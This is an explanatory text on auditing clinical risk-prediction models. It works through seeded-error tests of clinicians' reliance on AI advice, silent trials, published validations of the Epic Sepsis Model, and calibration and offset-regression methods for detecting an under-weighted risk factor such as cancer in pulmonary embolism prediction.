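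Reviewing red alerts can't reveal an under-weighted risk factor, because the tool may show green when it underestimates a risk. It is therefore worth examining why clinicians with the tool classed 50% of eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes. The difference could also be due to chance, since they tested many outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons. Checking a sample of the patients whom clinicians did not class as at risk would help to explain the difference.

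### A seeded-error reader test

A hospital can measure its staff's over-reliance by putting known errors into written cases, as the experiments above did. The test doesn't require live patients, and nobody should alter the output clinicians see for real patients.

In the invented department, the auditor starts with cancer patients whose correct risk of embolism is slightly above the 5% threshold for a scan, and prepares two versions of each case. One shows the correct probability, such as 8%, with cancer listed first in the explanation. The other shows the faulty model's estimate for the same patient, about 4%, with cancer missing from the three listed factors. The auditor randomly assigns which version each doctor sees. Because models tend to be wrong about difficult patients, this helps separate the effect of a wrong estimate from the difficulty of the case. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis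 Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but harder cases could explain part of that gap.

The doctor reads the case and decides whether to scan before seeing any advice. The software locks that answer and shows the probability and its explanation, and the doctor then decides again. The correct answer is to scan, because the patient's correct risk is above the threshold, even if this patient turned out to have no clot. The test also needs patients who should not have a scan, or doctors could score perfectly by scanning everyone.

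Suppose that 30 doctors each judge eight of these cancer cases, four in each version:

| Advice shown | First decision | Number | Scan after advice | No scan after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (about 4%) | Scan | 90 | 54 | 36 |
| Wrong (about 4%) | No scan | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| Right (about 8%) | Scan | 90 | 87 | 3 |
| Right (about 8%) | No scan | 30 | 21 | 9 |

Two rates summarize the result:

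wrong advice followed = correct first decisions abandoned after wrong advice / all correct first decisions that met wrong advice = 36/90 = 40%

right advice rejected = wrong first decisions kept after right advice / all wrong first decisions that met right advice = 9/30 = 30%

Chanda and colleagues report the same behaviour the other way round, as the share of wrong advice resisted and the share of right advice adopted, both about 64%. Three doctors in the table dropped a scan despite correct advice, which gives a rough idea of how often doctors change their minds for reasons other than wrong advice.

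The doctors chose to scan in 75% of cases on their own, 90% after correct advice and 47% after wrong advice. These figures can be used to estimate harm in the department, where the model gives 60 cancer patients who have an embolism a score below 5%. If doctors made the final decision and behaved as they did in the test, they would scan 45 of the 60 without the model but only 28 with it, so 17 more patients with a clot would go without a scan.

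The auditor should include enough decisions to give a reasonably precise estimate. Chanda and colleagues recorded 48 decisions in which a doctor's first answer was correct and the advice was wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the share in which the doctor resisted the advice ran from 51% to 78%. Decisions by the same doctor also tend to be similar, so adding doctors helps more than adding cases per doctor.

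The proportion of errors also affects how doctors behave. If half the advice is absurd, they will soon distrust all of it. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, and a local test can do the same. The auditor should tell the doctors beforehand that some advice may be wrong, and show them afterwards which advice was wrong. The warning may make them more careful than usual.

To find out whether the explanation helps, the auditor can show a randomly chosen group of doctors the probability alone. If these doctors follow wrong advice as often as those who also see an explanation, the explanation is not protecting patients. After the final decision, the auditor can ask the doctors whether any important factor was missing from the list. Asking earlier would hint that one was. Ratings of confidence or usefulness cannot replace these counts. In the insulin study, average confidence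 rose from 7.2 to 8.5 out of 10, although the senior clinicians' doses hardly improved.

Hospitals can use the same cases to test a remedy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, randomized 72 physicians trained in AI to test whether a prompt designed to change behaviour reduces uncritical acceptance of a language model's advice. A hospital that tries such a prompt should again count how often doctors accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, because a prompt that made them reject all advice would also reduce the share of wrong advice they follow.

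## Preparing an audit and testing the model on local patients

Clinicians catch only some of a model's errors, so a hospital has to look for the rest before anyone acts on the model's output. Before calculating anything, the auditor decides what the model is for, which failures to look for, how to find out who had the disease, and which predictions to count. These choices largely determine whether the audit finds an under-weighted risk factor.

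### The intended use and the cost of each error

The audit begins with a written statement of who will use the model, for which patients, when, and for what decision. In the invented department, an emergency doctor who suspects pulmonary embolism in an adult gets a probability from the model as soon as the D-dimer result arrives, and orders a CT scan if that probability is 5% or higher. Patients already on a ward fall outside this use, so the audit would not count good results for them. It also would not count a high probability that appeared after the doctor had ordered the scan.

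The statement should also specify how harmful each kind of error is. Setting the threshold at 5% implies that one missed embolism is as harmful as 19 unnecessary scans, and the doctors should confirm that they accept this. The auditor can then weigh the model's errors on the same scale. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 cancer patients score below 5%, including the 60 whose embolisms the model misses. Scanning all 800 would find those 60 embolisms but would involve 740 unnecessary scans. On the hospital's scale, 60 missed embolisms are as harmful as 1,140 unnecessary scans, so scanning all 800 would be better than scanning none of them.

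### Ranking the possible failures

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes how to plan the search for errors. The auditor considers how the model could go wrong in its clinical task, maps the parts of the system that could contribute to each error and works out the consequences. The abstract describes this as a joint job for developers and users. Sharing the work makes sense because the developer knows which labels and inputs went into training, while the hospital knows how its staff record cancer and when they order scans.

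The list of possible failures soon becomes too long to test everything at once. A team can rank them with failure mode and effects analysis, a method from the aerospace and car industries. Hospitals have used it since the early 1990s, according to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012). The team scores each failure for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection, typically from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores. In an example from *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, a hardware failure scores only 5 (1 × 5 × 1) because it is rare and obvious. A model's lack of robustness scores 240 (3 × 8 × 10), with the maximum score for difficulty of detection.

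Three rows for the invented department might look like this:

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records missed many cancers, so cancer has too little weight | Cancer patients with a clot score below 5% and get no scan | 9 | 6 | 9 | 486 | Compare observed and expected embolisms among patients in a cancer registry |
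| The model relies on signs that a doctor already suspects a clot | The probability rises only after the doctor has ordered the scan | 5 | 5 | 8 | 200 | Count only predictions made before the order |
| A software update stops passing on the cancer code | Cancer patients get the same score as everyone else | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 | Run made-up test patients after every update |

The products are imprecise because the scores are judgements. An assessor could raise the likelihood of the software fault from 2 to 4 without any new evidence, which would double its product. The ranking is good enough for deciding what to test first, but a low product is a poor reason to skip a test. The software fault could kill patients and takes an afternoon to check for, even though it ranks last here.

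### Groups and performance floors

The auditor next writes down which risk factors and patient groups to test and how well the model has to perform in each, and dates the document before anyone sees a result. Otherwise the auditor may choose a standard because the model meets it. The auditor may also report faults that aren't there, since about two in every 40 groups will fail a statistical test at the usual 5% level by chance.

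The list should include the established risk factors for the disease, even those the model doesn't use as inputs. It should also include combinations that earlier evidence points to, such as military sexual trauma in women for a model that predicts suicide risk.

The hospital should base its floor, the worst result it will accept, on the decision the model supports. For cancer patients in the department, it could require an observed-to-expected ratio no higher than 1.25 and a predicted probability of at least 5% for at least 80% of those who have an embolism. The faulty model meets neither requirement. Its ratio is 1.88, and it predicts a probability of at least 5% for only 90 of the 150 patients with an embolism (60%).

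Requiring a minimum AUROC in each patient group is not enough, because a model can meet it and still miss most cases in one group. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 among patients under 34 and 0.75 among those over 69. But at the alert threshold, it flagged only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group, compared with 67% in the older one. The model ranked young patients well but gave most of those with sepsis a score too low to trigger an alert.

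The auditor also has to specify in the plan how many patients each group needs. With 1,000 cancer patients and 150 embolisms, chance alone could move the ratio by about 15% either way. With 100 patients and 15 embolisms, it could move the ratio by nearly 50%, so a ratio of 1.3 could easily be due to chance. If a group is too small, the auditor should record it as untested, because recording a pass would hide the lack of evidence.

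### Deciding who had the disease

The same model can look better or worse depending on the reference standard. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one model's scores with three standard definitions of sepsis in 198,494 hospital visits. Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. The definition used for US hospital quality reports gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94, and the one used for public health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85.

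Sepsis-3 isn't necessarily the right standard for an audit, even though the developer designed the model to predict it. The definition counts a patient only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out sepsis that nobody treated. It may also date the illness too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Sepsis is probably easier to spot on paper than on a busy ward, but an alert two hours before the Sepsis-3 onset may still come too late to help much.

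A CT scan is the obvious standard for pulmonary embolism, but a model in use influences who gets one. Suppose that 24 of the 60 cancer patients whose embolisms the model missed later return with worse symptoms and get a diagnosis. The hospital then knows of 90 + 24 = 114 embolisms among its cancer patients. The model predicted 80, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.43 instead of 1.88. The apparent shortfall is 34 embolisms, about half the real shortfall of 70.

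The best correction is to scan a random sample of the patients who score below the threshold, if this is safe and they agree. Suppose the department scans one in four of its 800 low-scoring cancer patients and finds 15 embolisms among those 200. Each scanned patient stands for four, so:

estimated embolisms = 90 + 15 / 0.25 = 150

The ratio is back to 1.88. With only 15 embolisms in the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.2, which is above 1. The department could spare people needless radiation by scanning a larger share of patients with a predicted risk just below 5% and a smaller share of those near zero. It would then divide the number of cases found in each band by the share of that band it scanned.

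When random scans aren't acceptable, the auditor can contact every low-scoring patient after a few months and search other hospitals' records and the death register. These methods will miss small clots that dissolve without causing harm, and they may pick up a few clots that formed after the visit.

The auditor can show how much the missing cases matter. If the search finds a share *d* of the embolisms among low-scoring cancer patients, the real ratio is

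(90 + 24 / *d*) / 80

The ratio is 1.43 if the search found every case and 1.88 if it found 40% of them. Cases the search missed can only raise the ratio, so a ratio well above 1 is strong evidence of a fault even with poor follow-up, but a ratio of 1 is reassuring only if the follow-up is good.

### Running a silent trial

A silent trial runs the model on current patients but hides the stored output from the people treating them. The model therefore can't influence which tests doctors order, although doctors will still leave some patients untested. Developers often skip such trials. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8 of 20 studies had tested a system live or prospectively, while 7 had relied entirely on old records.

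Before the trial starts, the hospital fixes the model version and the threshold. The software stores the inputs, probability and time of every prediction. The auditor also needs the time of each doctor's first relevant order, such as a scan or a blood thinner. Whoever decides which patients had the disease should not see the model's output. The trial should continue until the smallest group in the plan has enough cases.

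A silent trial also exposes technical faults. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system installed at six Canadian hospitals that requires a silent trial before clinicians see a model's results. At one hospital, 92 of 607 attempts to run a model on heart images failed because the imaging study didn't contain the right kind of image. A check of other models on the platform found missing files and a label that named the wrong type of scan.

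Clinicians' ratings can't replace the reference standard. Clinicians at the same hospital approved of 78% of the results they rated, but rated only 15% of all results. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians look at flagged or disputed cases more often than at others, so the approval rate doesn't measure accuracy. If a model gives a cancer patient a low probability and the doctor agrees, probably nobody will look at the case again.

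The auditor should count only predictions that came early enough to help. In the department, the predicted risk reaches 5% for 90 of the 150 cancer patients with an embolism. If 40 of them reached it only after a doctor had ordered the scan, the model could have alerted someone in time in only 50 cases.

### What early validations of the Epic Sepsis Model found

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of this timing problem. Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The original version is a logistic model that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

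In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, it missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) and flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), only 12% of which involved sepsis.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* includes Epic's response. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more than 67% of cases, and changing the threshold does not change the AUROC. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The model had flagged these patients, who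 had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. That is a real benefit, but the model flagged about 38 hospitalizations for each of these patients.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the two AUROCs to Epic's labels. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, and clinicians miss some cases.

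Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing mattered. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan and took the highest score each patient had received up to a given point:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
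| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When the researchers excluded predictions made after such an order, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

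The likely explanation is leakage. A doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, and the model, which uses antibiotics as an input, raises the patient's score. An ordinary validation counts this as a correct early warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

Leakage doesn't explain the whole fall, because any model has less information early in a stay. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell between the last two stages, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Earlier, sparser data may therefore account for more than half of the fall.

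Leakage can also cause under-weighting. If a model for pulmonary embolism uses an order for blood thinners as an input, the order will predict clots so well that the fitting procedure will give cancer a lower weight. Patients whose doctor has already ordered the drug still get a high probability, but a cancer patient whom nobody suspects of having a clot gets a probability that is too low. An auditor who includes predictions made after the order may not notice this error.

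Results from other hospitals varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model covering 11 sets of results. The individual AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The pooled figure is less reliable than a total of 922,754 patients would normally make it, because two of the three studies took place at Michigan over overlapping periods and probably counted some hospitalizations twice. For the study by Kamran and colleagues, the meta-analysis used the AUROC of 0.62, not the 0.47 for predictions made before clinicians acted.

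TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports Epic's response that the analysis mostly covered its first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. The objection is fair for the newer version, but Epic's own figures from August 2025 show that more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original, compared with 95 using the new one.

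### Testing the newer version

Version 2, released in 2022, is a tree ensemble that hospitals can retrain on their own records. Epic cited *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated version 2 on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. The AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures, which is good evidence that the scores don't just reflect clinicians' existing suspicions.

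The sepsis model still produces many false alarms. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, so it gave a usable warning in about 42% of all cases there.

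The evaluation used Sepsis-3, so it did not count sepsis that nobody treated. The model was already in use, and its alerts may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that helped define a case as sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that this effect was small. The researchers reported the sepsis rate, typical score and AUROC for each group by age, sex, race and ethnicity, but not for clinical risk factors such as cancer, so the study can't show whether the model under-weights one of them.

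Dutta and colleagues ran a true silent trial of version 2, which had been retrained on records from the same hospital system. At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of the Sepsis-3 cases, typically 3.4 hours ahead. Of the flagged patients, 11% had sepsis. The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When the researchers treated them as probabilities, predicted risk differed from observed risk by an average of about 5 percentage points, which is more than the 2.9% of visits that involved sepsis. A hospital that needs probabilities would have to convert the scores using its own data.

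Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall significantly when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognized sepsis. This is true for the Sepsis-3 definition when the cut-off is the first order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Part of this drop may come from a change in which patients remained in the comparison, since a measure of precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time.

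Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 silently at three Boston-area hospitals without retraining it. The AUROC was 0.86 when they took one score per hospitalization, as most studies do. They used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This makes the model look more accurate than it is, because it discards false alarms from earlier in a septic patient's stay, and because most patients without sepsis went home within hours, which left little time for false alarms.

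Tuttle and colleagues then scored the model hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. In Wong and colleagues' study, the AUROC for individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon was much higher, at 0.75 to 0.85. Retraining and the method of scoring may each explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, while pooling all hours can raise a model's AUROC if its scores reflect the fact that sepsis usually appears early.

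Many hospitals silence further alerts for several hours after the first one, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend. In the Boston data, an eight-hour silence reduced the hourly AUROC to 0.53, because an early false alert could block a later correct one. A silent trial should therefore apply the hospital's planned silencing rule.

Even a good silent trial can't show that patients will benefit, because nobody acts on the output. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared children's emergency visits before and after two sites switched on a different model. When the researchers accounted for the threshold and the timing of alerts, the model was less accurate than the vendor had reported. Yet children with sepsis got their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner after the model was switched on. The share of children with sepsis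 who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that could be due to chance.

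## Testing whether a known risk factor carries enough weight

Once a silent trial has stored the model's probabilities and the hospital has found out who had the disease, an auditor can test the risk factors in the plan one at a time. There are four tests, described here from least to most demanding. Counting cases and running a regression need only a table of stored predictions and outcomes. Editing records requires a copy of the model that the auditor can run, and inspecting the model requires access to its inner workings. Editing and inspection show how the model treats a factor, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with outcomes, but they can reveal one kind of error that such a comparison misses.

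### Observed and expected cases

The cheapest test compares the observed-to-expected ratio of patients who have the factor with that of patients who don't. *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies* treats the expected number as fixed and gives an approximate standard error for the logarithm of the ratio:

standard error = √((1 − observed rate) / number of cases)

For the cancer patients in the invented department, this is √(0.85/150), or 0.075. The 95% confidence interval runs from the ratio divided by 1.16 to the ratio multiplied by 1.16, where 1.16 is *e* to the power of 1.96 × 0.075.

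| Patients | Embolisms found | Embolisms expected | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active cancer (1,000) | 150 | 80 | 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.17 |
| No active cancer (9,000) | 450 | 520 | 0.87 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Active cancer and a prediction of 3% to 7% (300) | 27 | 13.5 | 2.00 | 1.40 to 2.87 |

The model fails because the whole interval for cancer patients lies above 1.25, the highest ratio the audit plan allows. Its probabilities for other patients are slightly too high. An interval from 0.9 to 1.6 would have been inconclusive, because it includes both a perfect ratio and unacceptable ones.

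The last row covers the patients whose care the error affects most. A cancer patient who scores 60% will get a scan even if the real risk is 75%, but one who scores 4% may go home without one. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of death after a heart attack that overestimated risks above 20%. It was accurate between 5% and 10%, where a treatment threshold is more likely to fall, so it could still be useful. A model can also have a good overall ratio but be wrong near the threshold, if its errors there and at high risk cancel out.

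Riley and colleagues also recommend judging calibration with a smoothed curve instead of a few groups of patients. When they divided the heart attack patients into tenths by predicted risk, nine of the ten groups had predictions below 20%, which hid most of the error. An auditor with enough cases can draw one curve for cancer patients and another for everyone else.

*Performance of the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Calculator* (Johnson, Frideres and colleagues, 2026) tested the PREVENT equations on 30,687 US veterans with rheumatoid arthritis and 231,752 without it. The patients with arthritis had 1.83 times as much cardiovascular disease as the equations predicted, and those without it had 1.44 times as much. Because the equations under-predicted disease in both groups, the error specific to arthritis is closer to 1.83/1.44, or 1.27. Without the comparison group, the whole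 shortfall could have been mistaken for under-weighting of arthritis.

Johnson and colleagues also tried a version of PREVENT that includes HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. This version lowered the ratio for arthritis patients to 1.21, and they suggest considering it for such patients. But it also lowered the ratio in the comparison group, to 0.88. The ratio for arthritis patients is therefore 1.38 times that of the comparison group, slightly more than the earlier 1.27. The new version predicts higher risks for everyone, which brings the predicted total for arthritis patients closer to the actual total but doesn't make the equations any better at accounting for the risk arthritis adds.

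For a continuous factor, the auditor can calculate the ratio separately for each range of values. Among the arthritis patients, it was highest (2.18) in the 20% with the lowest LDL cholesterol. A model in which less cholesterol always means less risk would rate this group as low-risk on cholesterol.

Differences in testing can distort the ratio. *The investigation and prevalence of pulmonary embolism among emergency department patients* examined people with flare-ups of chronic lung disease. After adjustment for other factors, the odds that doctors looked for an embolism were 1.65 times as high in patients with a history of cancer. If doctors scan cancer patients more readily, they find a larger share of the clots in that group, and the comparison overstates how much cancer is under-weighted.

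Follow-up can have a similar effect. Obra, Singh and colleagues found in *Systematic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* that 177 of 690 clinical scoring tools relied on follow-up to decide who had the outcome. The researchers who developed one of these tools, a rule for scanning head injuries, left out the patients they couldn't reach. Cancer patients who return to the hospital every few weeks are easier to trace, so the auditor should report the share of each group that follow-up reached.

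### The model's own prediction as an offset

A regression can turn the two ratios into a single measure of the missing weight, and it lets the auditor take other factors into account. The auditor fits this equation to all 10,000 patients:

logit P(*Y* = 1) = *a* + logit(*p*) + *g*·*z*

Here logit means log-odds, *Y* is 1 for a patient who had an embolism, *p* is the model's probability, and *z* is 1 for a patient with cancer and 0 for anyone else. The term logit(*p*) is an offset, which means its coefficient is fixed at one (*Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*). The regression therefore estimates only the corrections the model needs, which are *a* for every patient and a further *g* for those with cancer. If *g* is zero, the model already accounts fully for cancer.

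The group averages in the department give approximate values:

*a* = ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.0578/0.9422) = −2.94 + 2.79 = −0.15

*a* + *g* = ln(0.15/0.85) − ln(0.08/0.92) = −1.73 + 2.44 = 0.71

*g* = 0.71 + 0.15 = 0.86

Patients without cancer have real odds about 14% lower than the model's, because *a* is −0.15 and *e* to the power of −0.15 is 0.86. The model gives cancer a weight of 0.35 when the correct weight is 1.21, and *g* is the difference. This is equivalent to an odds ratio of 2.4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9 to 2.9. To correct a cancer patient's probability, the auditor adds both *a* and *g*, a total of 0.71, to the log-odds. This doubles the odds, so a patient who scores 4% has a real risk of nearly 8% and should get a scan.

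A regression on individual patients would give a somewhat larger *g* than these averages do, because averaging probabilities shrinks differences in log-odds. The auditor should use the probabilities at full precision, because a low probability rounded to 0% has log-odds of minus infinity and the regression can't run.

Cancer patients are older than average, so a positive *g* could mean that the model gives too little weight to age. The auditor can add age to the regression beside cancer. If *g* then falls from 0.86 to 0.1, age or something closely related to it explains most of the error. *External Validation of the Modified 4C Deterioration Model and 4C Mortality Score* describes a similar procedure at a Swiss hospital. The researchers added a ratio of two types of white blood cell to two COVID-19 risk scores, held the other weights constant, and estimated only the ratio's weight. They decided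 whether the ratio belonged in the score using a likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the regression fits with and without the extra term.

If a model's predictions are too extreme overall, this can hide the under-weighting of a risk factor. Van Calster and colleagues, in their 2019 article on calibration, describe a model for coronary artery disease whose calibration slope was 0.63 at an Austrian hospital, which means its predictions there were much too extreme. Patients with high predictions from such a model generally have the disease less often than predicted. A risk factor that is common among them will therefore tend to get a negative *g*, even if the model gives it too little weight compared with the other inputs.

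The remedy is to rerun the regression with a free slope, replacing logit(*p*) with *b*·logit(*p*). If *g* hardly changes, the fault is in the weight the model gives the factor. If *g* changes a lot, the result is ambiguous, because the slope can also absorb a real error in that weight. For example, if cancer were the model's only input, every patient would have one of two predictions. A slope of about 3.5 would correct them as well as a *g* of 0.86 would, so no amount of data from that model could separate the two explanations.

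In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (2017), Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues applied these stages to a model that predicts whether a pregnancy that doctors can't locate on ultrasound will fail, is in the womb, or is ectopic (growing outside it). Its developers had data on only 197 women, 12 of whom had an ectopic pregnancy. In newer data, a general correction of the intercepts and slopes greatly improved the predictions. But likelihood ratio tests still favoured re-estimating the weights of individual inputs, so the improvement did not show that each weight was right.

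Cancer codes are often wrong, and checking all 10,000 charts to correct them is impractical. Offset regression also lets the auditor check a smaller sample, made up of all 600 patients with an embolism and a random 600 of the 9,400 without one. Choosing patients by outcome makes *a* meaningless but leaves *g* valid, because the sampling shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. With the department's numbers, the confidence interval for *g* would run from about 0.5 to 1.2, which is wide but clearly above zero.

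In a very large dataset, a harmless *g* can be statistically significant. For example, a *g* of 0.05 moves a probability of 5% to 5.2%. The auditor should therefore count how many patients the correction would move across the action threshold.

### Records that differ only in the factor

The auditor can also measure the model's response to a factor directly. For a few hundred real patients without cancer, the auditor runs the model on each record, changes the cancer entry to "yes" in a copy, runs the model again and subtracts the first log-odds from the second. The test needs no outcome data, so a hospital can do it before a silent trial starts. In a logistic model without interactions, the difference is the same for every patient and equals the cancer coefficient. In a tree ensemble or neural network, the difference varies between patients, so the auditor should look at its spread as well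 as its average, especially among patients near the threshold.

Cancer raises the faulty model's log-odds by 0.35, an odds ratio of 1.42. To judge whether that is too little, the auditor needs a published figure from similar patients. Courtney, Kline and colleagues, in *Clinical features from the history and physical examination*, studied 7,940 patients whom doctors at 12 US emergency departments had tested for pulmonary embolism. After adjustment for 24 other features, active cancer had an odds ratio of 1.92 for a clot in the lungs or a deep vein. That is 0.65 on the log scale, so the faulty model gives cancer a little over half the published weight.

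The published odds ratio of 1.92 is much lower than the department's own 3.35. The department's figure is a crude ratio, which compares all patients with cancer to all patients without it. Cancer patients are more likely to be older, to have had recent surgery or to be confined to bed, so the crude ratio includes the effects of these factors as well as the effect of cancer. The published figure is an adjusted ratio, which compares patients who are alike in those respects. Editing only the cancer entry in a record also keeps the other factors the same, so the auditor should compare the model's response with the adjusted ratio. Using the crude ratio would make many sound models appear to give cancer too little weight.

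Adjustment can also raise an odds ratio, even when the other factor is equally common in both groups. Suppose that, without cancer, half of patients have a 5% risk and half have a 50% risk, and that cancer triples the odds in each half. The risks with cancer are then 13.6% and 75%. Averaged over both halves, the risk is 27.5% without cancer and 44.3% with it, which gives a crude odds ratio of 2.1 rather than 3. So two correct studies can have different odds ratios for the same factor because they adjusted for different things.

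A risk factor's weight also depends on which patients are studied. Courtney and colleagues point out that a factor that causes clots in the general population, such as obesity, may not help to predict them among people who already have symptoms. Obesity was not a significant predictor in their data, and current smoking had an odds ratio of 0.60. Everyone in the study had chest pain or breathlessness, which smoking and cancer can both cause in many ways other than through a clot. The weight also depends on how the factor is defined, since active cancer predicted clots but treated, inactive cancer did not.

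Courtney and colleagues did not adjust for D-dimer, which the department's model uses. Cancer can raise D-dimer without a clot, so a high result is weaker evidence of an embolism in a cancer patient. A good model that uses D-dimer might therefore give cancer a weight below 0.65. A large gap between the model's weight and the published one is a reason to investigate, but whether the model's weight is wrong has to be decided by comparing its predictions with patient outcomes.

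Editing one entry can also create a patient who could not exist. *Toward universal representations of the living* (Vallée, 2026) gives the example of hemoglobin, hematocrit and red blood cell count, which rise and fall together. If an auditor lowers only the hemoglobin, the record contains an impossible combination of values. The model has seen nothing like it in training, so its answer shows little about how it responds to real anemia.

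Cancer poses the same difficulty because it comes with chemotherapy, scans and abnormal blood results. In the earlier model, which gives cancer a weight of 0.41 and chemotherapy 0.80, changing only the cancer entry adds 0.41, while changing both adds 1.21. The auditor should test both edits, because some patients are treated and others are not, and ask a doctor whether a sample of the edited records is believable. The auditor can also compare real cancer patients with real patients without cancer who have a similar age and D-dimer. This avoids impossible records, but the pairs will differ in more than cancer.

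### Reading the model

An auditor can inspect some models directly. An additive model calculates the log-odds as a sum of separate terms, one for each input, so the auditor can plot each term as a curve and see, for example, that the curve for age is flat after 70 or that the cancer term is 0.35. A term with an unexpected sign, like the one for asthma in the pneumonia data, is a reason to investigate. But a small cancer term may be correct if the chemotherapy term accounts for the rest of the risk associated with cancer.

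For other models, auditors often use Shapley values, a feature attribution method from game theory. The method starts from the average prediction and reveals the patient's inputs one at a time, recording how much the prediction changes at each step. Each change depends on the order in which the inputs are revealed, so an input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. The values for one patient add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average one. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations of inputs to evaluate, so software usually approximates the values.

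The result also depends on how the software fills in the inputs it hasn't revealed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes two methods. The observational method uses values typical of patients who share the inputs revealed so far. The interventional method draws values from all patients, ignoring any correlation with the revealed inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that this choice substantially affects the attributions, and that correlated inputs can make them misleading.

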